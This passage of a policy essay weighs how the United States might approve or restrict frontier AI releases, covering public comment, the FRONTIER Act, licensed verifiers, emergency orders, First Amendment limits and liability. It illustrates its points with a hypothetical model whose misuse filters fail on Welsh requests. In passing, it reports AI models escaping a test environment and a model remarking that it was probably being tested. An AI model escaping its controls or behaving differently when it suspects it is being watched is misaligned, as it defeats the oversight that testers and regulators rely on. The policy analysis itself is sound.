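2. the test results, Alder's account of its safeguards and the agency's own assessment, without the details that would help an attacker;
3. a draft decision with reasons and proposed conditions;
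4. the comments, and a log of meetings between officials and Alder;
5. the final decision, with replies to the significant comments, a statement of what the agency still doesn't know, and an expiry date;
6. reports of incidents and changes after release.

The regulator could publish the first notice while the model is still in training. In *Certified Safe*, this is when the regulator and the developer list the safety requirements and design an experiment for each. Inviting comment then would let outsiders propose tests before anyone had a stake in the results. A university laboratory, for example, could ask for tests in Welsh, and the developer could run them without delaying the release.

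The agency would have to answer any comment that, if true, would change the decision or one of its conditions. It would have to reply in full to the utilities about the six months they need, but one sentence would be enough for a competitor who only wants more study. It would also need a private channel for reports of working bypasses, since publishing a bypass before it is fixed would be reckless.

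Few releases should need the full process. EPA regulations treat a pesticide use as new if it significantly increases people's exposure to the ingredient or changes the route of exposure, and a similar test would suit AI. The full process would be right for a model that scores markedly higher on a dangerous capability. It would also be right for an existing model that the developer wants to move from selected partners to the general public, or from online access to free download. A model closely related to an approved one could have a short review without public comment. A notification would be enough for small changes, and the EPA (2025) has published draft guidance that sorts minor changes to pesticides in this way.

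Developers would prefer to call every new model an update. Tavium suggests comparing each version with the last one that went through a full docket, never with one that was exempted as similar. Otherwise, several small updates could add up to a new model that the public never had a chance to discuss.

Somebody also has to sign the decision, and Sexton considers both CAISI and licensed private verifiers. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but a president could pressure it. Private verifiers would be more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them. A government agency is the simpler choice for public comment and written reasons, because the APA binds agencies and not private firms. If Congress preferred private verifiers, it could have them do the testing and have an official publish the draft, answer the comments and sign the decision.

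### Whether a model is a product that an agency can approve

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that frontier AI is ready for approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that AI largely lacks: a product that stays the same, harms that doctors know how to look for, and experiments that both the regulator and the company accept.

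A drug is the same molecule for every patient, but other companies can retrain an AI model or build it into software that gives it new tools, and either may change what it can do. De Mooy adds that some risks arise only when several models work together, so testing one model would not reveal them. The best reply is to approve a package of the model, its safeguards, its tools and its means of access, and to require a new application for a substantial change to any of them. This covers what the developer does, but it works less well for the thousands of businesses that later build on the model, which may not know enough about it to test it.

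The FDA has decades of data on how drugs damage the liver, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and there may be harms no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare testing a model by attacking it to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Public comment helps a little, since a water engineer will think of failures that a computer scientist won't. But it can't supply probabilities, and it could fill the docket with frightening stories. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrifying scenario does not by itself justify the strictest response. An agency could reasonably ask each commenter how the harm would come about and which test or safeguard is relevant to it.

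The lack of agreed experiments is probably the hardest problem for comment on each model. The EPA has to publish guidelines on the data that pesticide applicants must supply, so commenters can argue about whether the evidence is good enough. Without such guidelines, commenters would have to argue over what to test for every AI model. Comment on individual models therefore depends on having general standards first. Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent. They point out that drug regulation began in 1906 with no power to block a drug before sale, and that it improved along with the science of clinical trials.

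Testing has improved since Carpenter and Ezell wrote, mostly for cyber capabilities. The government now has a benchmark for them, and testers can observe whether a model breaks into a practice network. Since 2025 the independent evaluator METR has also measured models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, which gives a rough common scale. But other developments have made testing harder. Carpenter and Ezell worried that a model might behave better in tests than in use, and in September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment this July. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, which informed commenters would want to read.

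Carpenter and Ezell's objection is now weakest for cyber capabilities, and a sensible agency would start there. It would base approval on test results where testers broadly agree on the tests. For less familiar dangers, it would say plainly how little it knew and approve the model for a shorter time.

Short approvals also help with models that change after release. The EPA's registration of Bayer's dicamba product expires automatically after two years. Until then, Bayer must report crop damage every January, and it has agreed in advance to a fast cancellation if it fails to adopt changes that the government's wildlife experts require. The expiry date matters most, because companies are slow to keep promises once they have approval and have much more reason to keep them when that approval is about to expire. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found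 that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

Cancelling an approval does not recall a product that people already have. When the Arizona court cancelled the dicamba approvals, the EPA let farmers spray what manufacturers had already shipped. A developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable, but it cannot retrieve one that people have downloaded. For downloadable models, only a decision made before release can be effective, and the government's present framework does not cover them.

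## The case for public comment on the general rules only

If comment on individual models cannot work without agreed standards, Congress could limit public comment to the standards themselves. On this third view, the public comments on how safe a frontier model must be, an agency sets the standard in a rule, and experts then apply the rule to each model, quickly and mostly in private.

This view separates questions of policy from questions of measurement. How much danger to the water supply a useful model can justify is a policy question, and a water utility has as much right to an opinion on it as a computer scientist. Public comments can't change whether Tamarack's filters stop 99.9 percent of attempts at misuse, which has to be measured. A general rule also treats rivals alike. Officials who write a standard before they know which company will fail it have less chance to reward a friend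 or punish a critic, and developers can read the standard before they spend money on training. Limiting comment to the general rule also avoids delaying every release for a comment period, though it still delays the rule itself.

American banking already works roughly like this. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, takes public comments on how much capital banks must hold, and its examiners then inspect each large bank in private. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes adapting this model to AI. A regulator would set minimum standards on a fixed cycle, and a standing team of government examiners would check each leading developer against them. The most detailed bill of this kind in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, now before the House of Representatives.

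### What the public would debate under the FRONTIER Act

The bill's most important rules would set minimum requirements for a "frontier AI framework", a developer's own written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risk. The rules must cover nine topics, including how the developer determines that a capability is dangerous, decides whether to release a model, and protects the model from theft. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review these rules at least once a year.

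Comments at this stage could do more than the Tamarack example has suggested so far, because a general rule can set a procedure for unforeseen problems. Nobody could have warned the agency about pump software a year in advance, but the utilities could have asked for a rule requiring any developer whose model finds serious flaws in industrial software to tell the software's makers and users some months before releasing the model. That rule would have protected the pumps even though it didn't mention them.

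The duties grow with the size of the company. Every developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on it. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, must also publish a framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed verifier.

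The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and it is too narrow in one respect, because the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. ARI expects pressure to lower it, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. A model with Tamarack's skills that took only 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train would fall outside the whole bill, including its emergency powers, and the government would have to go back to sending export-control letters.

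### Verification without approval

The FRONTIER Act does not require prior approval of models or public comment on individual ones. A large developer must register with the Commerce Department before it develops or deploys a frontier model, but it only has to provide information such as its names, addresses and owners, and the Under Secretary has no grounds under the bill to reject a complete registration. The developer decides whether to release a new model, and the report on that model may appear on the day of release.

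The verifier can see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. It must report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. The verifier has seven more days to give its opinion of the developer's response, and the developer must send that opinion to the government within 30 days of receiving the report. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an accident.

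These reports are due at set intervals rather than at each release, so a developer could launch a model, and perhaps replace it, between one report and the next. The bill also does not expressly penalise a developer for rejecting the verifier's advice. It allows fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to it. But a company that responds by rejecting a recommendation breaks the law only if the rules or its own published framework already required the recommended step. The government has few options between a recommendation and an emergency order.

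The system would also start slowly. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client, and that verifier's first report could take another six months. If everybody used the full time, the first report would arrive two years after enactment at the earliest. If no suitable verifier ever applied, developers would never have to hire one.

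### How an emergency order would work

Section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce act against an imminent catastrophic risk, comes closest to a power over releases. An order under this section can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, and it can apply to the whole model or only to certain users and uses. Each order must describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any repair that would solve the problem.

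Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the Secretary skips this step because the danger is too imminent, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of justifying it. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or sooner if the Secretary decides the hearing early and then takes no action for a week. To issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed, the Secretary must make a written finding with facts and reasons. A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or capricious.

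This would have improved on the Commerce Department's June letter, because section 8 would have entitled Anthropic to reasons, a way to get the restrictions lifted and a hearing. But under the bill, no judge may review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on a constitutional claim. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the department could have imposed and lifted the same restrictions under a provisional order without having to defend its reasons in court. ARI's blueprint is much stricter, because its emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them.

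Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop a restriction imposed on that ground in any other way. This protection depends on the ground officials give. The June letter cited military-intelligence uses, and a future Secretary could do the same. A court would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason for the restriction.

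Another weakness in the section, and a more important one for a system built on general rules, is that the bill does not require the Secretary to publish methods for judging this kind of danger. If the Secretary does publish them, a technical assessment must apply them before the Secretary makes a finding. A Secretary who wants more discretion therefore has an incentive to publish nothing. Congress could remove this incentive by adding the methods to the list of rules that the department must write, with public comment, in the first 180 days.

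### Tamarack under the bill

Suppose the bill has been law for several years and Alder is a very large developer. In March it begins to train Tamarack. It has registered, paid its fee and published its framework, so it needs nobody's consent. In June its staff discover that the model can break into pump software, and Alder mentions this in its quarterly confidential summary to the Under Secretary of risks from internal use. Alder adds filters, tests them as its framework requires and decides that Tamarack is fit to sell. Birchwood, the verifier Alder hired, could look at all of this, but it delivered its last report in May and the next isn't due until November.

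Alder releases Tamarack on September 1 and publishes its report on the model the same morning, with the details about pumps blacked out. The utilities first hear of it then.

On September 24, Birchwood learns that the filters fail on requests in Welsh and concludes that Tamarack now presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Birchwood must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours and file a supplemental report within seven days. On September 28, the Secretary issues a provisional order without warning. The order stops Tamarack from working on industrial control software but leaves the rest of the product on sale.

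Alder asks for a hearing on October 5, so the Secretary has until November 4 to decide. The Secretary upholds the order that day and issues a final order on November 6. The final order will lapse on February 4 unless the Secretary renews it. Meanwhile, Alder has retrained its filters in Welsh and 40 other languages. It applies on November 20 to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer by December 4.

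Four days from discovery to restriction is fast, and the restriction fits the problem. But the bill gives the utilities no say. They could not ask for six months to replace their software, because Alder alone decided to release, and they have no right to speak at the hearing.

The university laboratory that found the Welsh problem in the earlier example would also have trouble getting the government's attention. The bill lets members of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident", but the definition covers only theft of a model, loss of control, serious deception by a model and actual harm, so it excludes a bypass that hasn't yet hurt anybody. The laboratory would have to write to Alder and hope that Birchwood heard about it. Even when an incident qualifies, the Under Secretary must review a developer's report but may choose whether to review one from the public. ARI's *FRONTIER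 Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill has no route for whistleblowers inside the companies.

### Vague standards and precise ones

The division of labour works only if the rule contains the important choices. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers could make many of them, because the bill's benchmark, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, settles few. Each firm that wants a verifier's licence must submit a plan with its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. The licence is an order, so outsiders have no right to comment on the plan. The 99.9 percent figure might then appear in Birchwood's plan but not in any regulation. Another verifier's plan might use 99 percent, and Alder could choose which of the two to hire.

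ARI separates the question of whether a developer follows its framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough. An outside firm can check the first against a fixed text, but ARI regards the second as a matter of public policy and would never delegate it. The FRONTIER Act gives both questions to private firms, the first to the yearly auditor and the second to the verifier.

The Under Secretary could limit the damage by setting common tests and pass marks in the minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill also calls for and on which the public would comment. But precise rules go out of date. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at a House hearing on December 2, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology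 had changed entirely by then. A safeguard that just meets a pass mark of 99.9 percent lets through about one request when a person types a thousand, but about a thousand when a team of AI agents sends a million.

Supporters can reply that the rules need regular review, and the bill provides for a yearly review of the framework rules. Each verifier's plan must also explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. This sensibly lets the tests change faster than the rules. As a further safeguard, ARI's version allows a regulator to relax a technical requirement as safety science improves, but never to accept a lower margin of safety than before.

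The reply is sound but incomplete. A duty to review a rule is not a duty to change it, and every change to a binding requirement needs a new proposal and new comments. Writing the rule in terms that last would help. A requirement that filters withstand an attacker with $100,000 to spend would hold up much better than a percentage once AI agents arrive, since testers could work out each year what the money buys. Testers would still have to use judgment, so the agency ought to publish how they turned the rule into tests. It could also take comments on each verifier's plan before granting a licence. The public could then comment on many of the choices that the bill now leaves to those plans, and there would be far fewer plans than models.

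### Whether verifiers can be independent

Developers would choose their verifiers, and the bill doesn't provide for anybody else to pay them. Very few companies have $5 billion in revenue and have spent $10 billion on AI, so a verifier might get most of its income from one or two clients. If its harsh reports drove one of them away, it could lose half its business.

The bill tries to prevent this. Licence applicants must demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, and the department must write rules on conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent in practice. A verifier also loses its licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers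 a strong reason to report bad news. They may also recommend everything they can think of to protect themselves, and a report with 200 recommendations is of little use.

The bill then weakens the discipline by shielding verifiers from lawsuits. If a model that a licensed verifier assessed causes a catastrophe, the victims can sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and only if they prove wilful misconduct, rather than ordinary carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. The shield may be necessary to attract any verifiers, since few insurers would want to cover a catastrophe. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners do the same work alongside them, but thinks little could be worse for safety than a flourishing market of verifiers who are not liable for their own negligence.

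ARI would have the government do all the examinations at first, because no healthy market in verification exists yet. Private verifiers would come in later, one area of risk at a time. Developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator controls, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. In the last phase, a developer would choose one verifier for each area and the government would assign another, so the regulator could compare their findings. ARI's plan looks like the better design, but it needs far more government staff than CAISI can hire on $15 million a year.

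### The rival bills and their prospects

A Senate draft bill goes further than the FRONTIER Act on releases. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government would hold, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

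A power to block differs from a requirement of prior approval because the developer may go ahead if the government does nothing. It would fill the gap that let Alder release Tamarack before anyone outside the company had judged it. But "duty of care" is a very vague legal standard. Unless the final text also calls for rules, officials would decide what the standard means one model at a time, and the public would have no right to comment on the standard or the models.

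The House sponsors have moved a little in the same direction. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let the government issue corrective orders when a developer leaves serious risks unaddressed. These orders would supply the missing step between a verifier's advice and an emergency order. The outline would also require the Senate to confirm the official in charge, whom the Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint under the July text.

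| Proposal | Power over a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Emergency orders only | In committee, with no floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act, revised outline | Corrective orders for serious risks that a developer leaves unaddressed | Outline only |
| Senate draft | The government could block certain unsafe models | No published text in September, and no consensus bill by late November |
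| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | None reported; developers would publish and enforce safety frameworks and face civil penalties | Outline released on November 19 |

Other proposals are further from the idea of general rules applied by experts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators expected neither that bill, nor a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley, nor Senator Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence to move. In June, the House science committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), which would give the government a permanent tester under whichever system it adopted. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of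 the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors took it from a much longer discussion draft and introduced it seven weeks after that draft appeared, a speed that the online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* described with surprise. In September OpenAI endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits, the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The next day Brett Guthrie, who chairs the main House committee responsible for the bill, declined to set a date for a vote. He said it might have to wait until 2027, according to Mark (2026) in *No AI regulation until next year*.

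The bill will expire with the present Congress in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Faisal expects the new committee leaders to favour stronger oversight. The bill will still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation.

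## The case against any prior approval

Unless Congress passes one of these bills, a developer formally needs nobody's consent to release a frontier model in the United States. People who hold the fourth view want to keep it that way. They object to requiring consent at all, so a better comment period or fuller reasons for decisions would not change their minds.

Much of the writing on this side dates from May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering a rule requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Some of the critics who replied are open to narrower regulation. In a Cato Institute post, *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls drug-style approval "deeply flawed" but asks Congress for a statute limited to significant risks. EFF, the digital-rights group,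 thinks the cybersecurity risks may eventually justify some limited rules.

### The cost of waiting

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in reply to Hassett, begins with beta blockers. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europeans could buy it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that such delays cost thousands of lives a year. People blame officials when a drug harms patients, but hardly anyone blames them when patients die waiting for one, so officials have an incentive to be too slow. The Cato Institute adds that companies never develop some drugs because approval would cost too much.

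A comment period doesn't correct this bias and may make it worse. The water utilities know that Tamarack threatens them and will write in, but a patient won't know to write in about a treatment that a scientist would have found with Tamarack's help.

The bias is real, but the comparison with drugs exaggerates it. The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model stays current. The first figure covers everything from discovery to registration, including years of laboratory work and trials as well as the agency's review. A customer who waits an extra month for Tamarack can also keep using Alder's previous model, and so loses only the new model's advantage over the old one for that month. That loss could still be large if the new model finds pump flaws that the old one missed. Caution also sometimes saves lives, as it did when the FDA kept thalidomide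 off the American market.

Delay also has a drawback unrelated to customers. Helen Toner, who runs a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out in remarks published by Encode, an AI advocacy group, that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. A barrier to release does not address those risks, and it prolongs the time when a company has a powerful model that no independent expert can examine. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July supports her argument.

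### Who can afford to apply

Approval also favours companies that are already large. They can pay lawyers and survive a postponed launch, while a start-up, a university laboratory or an open-source developer may be unable to. Large companies' existing models also stay on sale during the delay. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes this point and adds that a certificate would give the public a false sense of security. Developers with full access to their own models still can't predict or eliminate their false outputs, so it is unclear how a government programme could certify a model as safe.

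The argument about size is weaker for frontier models than for most products, because a developer that can afford 10²⁶ operations of training can probably afford lawyers too. The argument is stronger for open-source developers, who may earn little from models they give away, and for small firms that modify somebody else's model. Congress could exempt many of these firms by setting a high threshold. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, so it would be hard to defend exempting all open-source developers, including those whose models exceed the threshold.

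### A lever over speech

The critics' most serious worry is political. If a company can't earn anything from a model until an official approves it, the official can ask for favours. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could begin by asking for safety measures and then restrict what models say. It cites China, where the government turned a registration process into a licensing regime and can now veto what AI products tell their users. Londoño thinks the risk of retaliation is particularly high for AI because people use it to write and make pictures. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) compares models to publishing and predicts that technical decisions will become political once a release needs permission.

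They are right about the incentive. But the government had no approval power in June, and its letter to Anthropic still made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone. Refusing to create a licence doesn't stop officials from blocking a model if they can use export controls instead. Londoño more or less concedes this. He thinks the present arrangement may be worse than an FDA for AI, because a vetting law would require officials to publish their reasoning and let companies and scientists contest it. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), he complains that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. So even people who want no approval at all need Congress to act, if only to restrict the executive's existing powers.

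### When a licence is a prior restraint

Some critics go further and say that an approval requirement would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government measures that stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. Under the usual summary of that burden, which comes from a concurring opinion, the government must show that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

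A licensing scheme is a milder form. It doesn't ban speech, but it makes the speaker get permission, and an official with complete discretion could use it to silence people he dislikes. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that courts will accept such a scheme if it has four safeguards:

1. clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
2. a prompt decision;
3. access to a court;
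4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Several of these rules come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. The Court required censors to license a film within a short, fixed time or go to court to stop it. The rules are looser when a permit does not depend on what the applicant wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require the *Freedman* procedure for permits for large gatherings in parks, though park officials still needed adequate standards.

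Notice and comment would help the agency set clear standards. If it has already published and explained a rule that filters must stop 99.9 percent of attempts at misuse, an official who refuses Tamarack has to cite that number rather than a dislike of Alder. But comment on each model could take too long. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court held that Chicago's film review was too slow because it could last 50 to 57 days before the matter reached a judge. A 30-day comment period, plus time to read and answer the comments, could easily exceed that. A court might well allow more time for testing a frontier model than for watching a film. Still, comment on the general rules is constitutionally safer than comment on each model, because the agency finishes it before anybody applies. Mark and Scher doubt that even ordinary rulemaking can keep up with AI.

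### Weights, code and outputs

The safeguards are necessary only if releasing a model counts as speech, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether it does. Mark and Scher give different answers for different parts of the model.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that developers use to train and run a model, because people write, read and discuss them. They rely mainly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required the program's author to get a licence to publish and teach it, and the trial court agreed that this was a prior restraint. On appeal, by their account, the judges distinguished the source code that programmers read from the object code that only instructs a machine. The case ended without leaving a binding precedent.

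A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often hundreds of billions of them. People don't use weights to express ideas to each other, so Mark and Scher liken them to object code and think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's outputs as the user's speech. The model has no speech rights, but a person who writes a pamphlet with its help is speaking, and readers have a right to receive the pamphlet. That protection complicates the answer about weights, because a government that keeps a model off the market also deprives people of a tool for speaking. A critic could add that a language model's only function is to produce language, so a judge can't neatly separate the model from the expression.

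The kind of test matters too. If an agency refuses to approve a model because it explains how to make a pathogen, the refusal depends on the content of the text. A court would then probably apply strict scrutiny, under which the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. A test of whether Tamarack can break into a practice network looks more like a test of conduct, and a court might apply a more lenient standard. Mark and Scher think approval could survive with either kind of test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful ways to settle disputes, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. An agency that feared a future pathogen could make a similar argument, though a court might find the risk of losing control over a model too speculative.

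The constitutional objection to prior approval is sound when an official can refuse a model without giving reasons and take as long as he likes, but it is much weaker when a statute provides narrow standards, a deadline and judicial review. *An FDA for AI* ignores this difference when it remarks that approval "sounds an awful lot like an unconstitutional prior restraint". Mark and Scher, who think approval is good policy for dangerous models, sensibly advise Congress to draft the law as if the First Amendment applied in full.

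### What the critics offer instead

The lightest alternative to prior approval is a voluntary arrangement. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Londoño argues that the government already has what it needs in its published guidelines and CAISI's testing agreements with developers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (October 2026), he also welcomes a voluntary "Joint Commitment" between the White House and leading AI companies, though he thinks it leaves questions open.

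California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois. Under SB 53, developers do not need anyone's approval to release a model. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but a developer with a weak framework can follow it, report the results honestly and still release a dangerous model.

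Liability would give Alder a reason to do better than a weak framework requires. If it releases Tamarack carelessly and somebody uses the model to poison a town's water, the victims can sue. The Cato Institute would rather have judges apply existing law to AI this way than have Congress write new rules. Liability is attractive because no official has to predict which dangers matter, and the company that knows most about the model has to pay for its mistakes.

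OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026 combines liability with compulsory testing. CAISI would have to evaluate a frontier model before release, which would give the government information about the model, but it could not block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. Developers would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed the blueprint clause by clause, found several gaps. The testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staff, OpenAI never defined "severe risk", and the liability section is a single principle that lawmakers would have to turn into law. The institute also warned that the blueprint could cancel state laws before the federal tests meant to replace them exist.

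Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has since asked for more, including mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" in its September proposal. Developers would run these tests before deployment to check whether a model behaves as they intend. It would be odd to ask for a gate that could never block a model, so OpenAI may now accept that some models should fail.

Anthropic has moved in roughly the opposite direction. In June it proposed a testing regime like aviation's, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. The export-control letter came two days later, and Anthropic then repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process, according to Frazier's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026). In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's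 *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators, whom developers could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. To stop the model, the government would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

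Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act but reverses the order of events. Under the Act, the Secretary can restrict a model first and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge must rule first, much as *Freedman* required for films. This protects developers well against a vindictive official but protects the water utilities much less. Before Tamarack's release, the government could show that the model breaks into pump software and that its filters fail in Welsh. But it would have no attacker to name, and a judge could reasonably doubt that the danger was imminent.

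Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. That is plausible if the court procedure would replace the export-control power, which does not require a judge's approval. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite part of the bill.

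### Harms that come too late to stop

Nearly all these alternatives assume that someone can correct a mistake after release, but nobody can take back open weights once people have downloaded them. Those people can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, whatever a court orders the developer to do. Mark and Scher observe that American governments have usually regulated after a disaster. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Society can recover and learn from a plane crash, but Mark and Scher doubt that it could do the same after a disaster caused by an AI system more capable than people.

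Liability has a related weakness, because it pays only after the loss. Money can't compensate the dead, and a company can't pay more than it has. If Alder is worth $20 billion and Tamarack could do $200 billion of damage, Alder's owners have no financial reason to worry about the other $180 billion. A small developer that gives its weights away may have almost nothing to lose. Victims would also have to prove which model the attacker used. Compulsory insurance would help pay damages, if any insurer would sell it, but it wouldn't help victims prove that.

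None of this shows that every release needs consent. For a model that its developer can switch off, OpenAI's compulsory testing and a power to go to court might be enough, if the judge could act within days and without waiting for an attack to be imminent. For open weights, the tests and the judge's decision would both have to come before the developer posts the files, and a law requiring developers to wait for them would be very close to prior approval.

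## Whether the procedure can keep pace with model releases

Federal agencies usually take years to write an important rule, while leading AI developers release new models every few months. An agency that had to write a new rule for each model would never catch up. But deciding whether one model meets an existing rule is a much smaller job. Even when an agency does write a rule, the comment period takes up little of the time.

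In 2025, the gaps between major releases from the same company ranged from about one month to four. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, GPT-5.1 on November 12 and GPT-5.2 on December 11. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, Opus 4.1 on August 5 and Opus 4.5 on November 24. In 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos in April and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the same month OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. Some of these models were modest updates, which an agency could exempt from a full review. Still, a 30-day comment period is as long as the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

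### How long a rule takes

The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traced 16 significant rules that four agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took an average of just over four years to complete.

| Agency | Average, start to final rule | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Just over 1 year | 0.7 years | 1.8 years |
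| Department of Transportation | Just over 3 years | 1.9 years | 5.1 years |
| EPA | 5.5 years | 4.2 years | 6.4 years |
| FDA | 7 years | 0.9 years | 13.9 years |

For the sixteen rules GAO examined, agencies spent an average of about 2.6 years on each rule before publishing a proposal and about 1.6 years after. Sixteen rules are too few to represent the whole government, and the agencies estimated the starting dates themselves.

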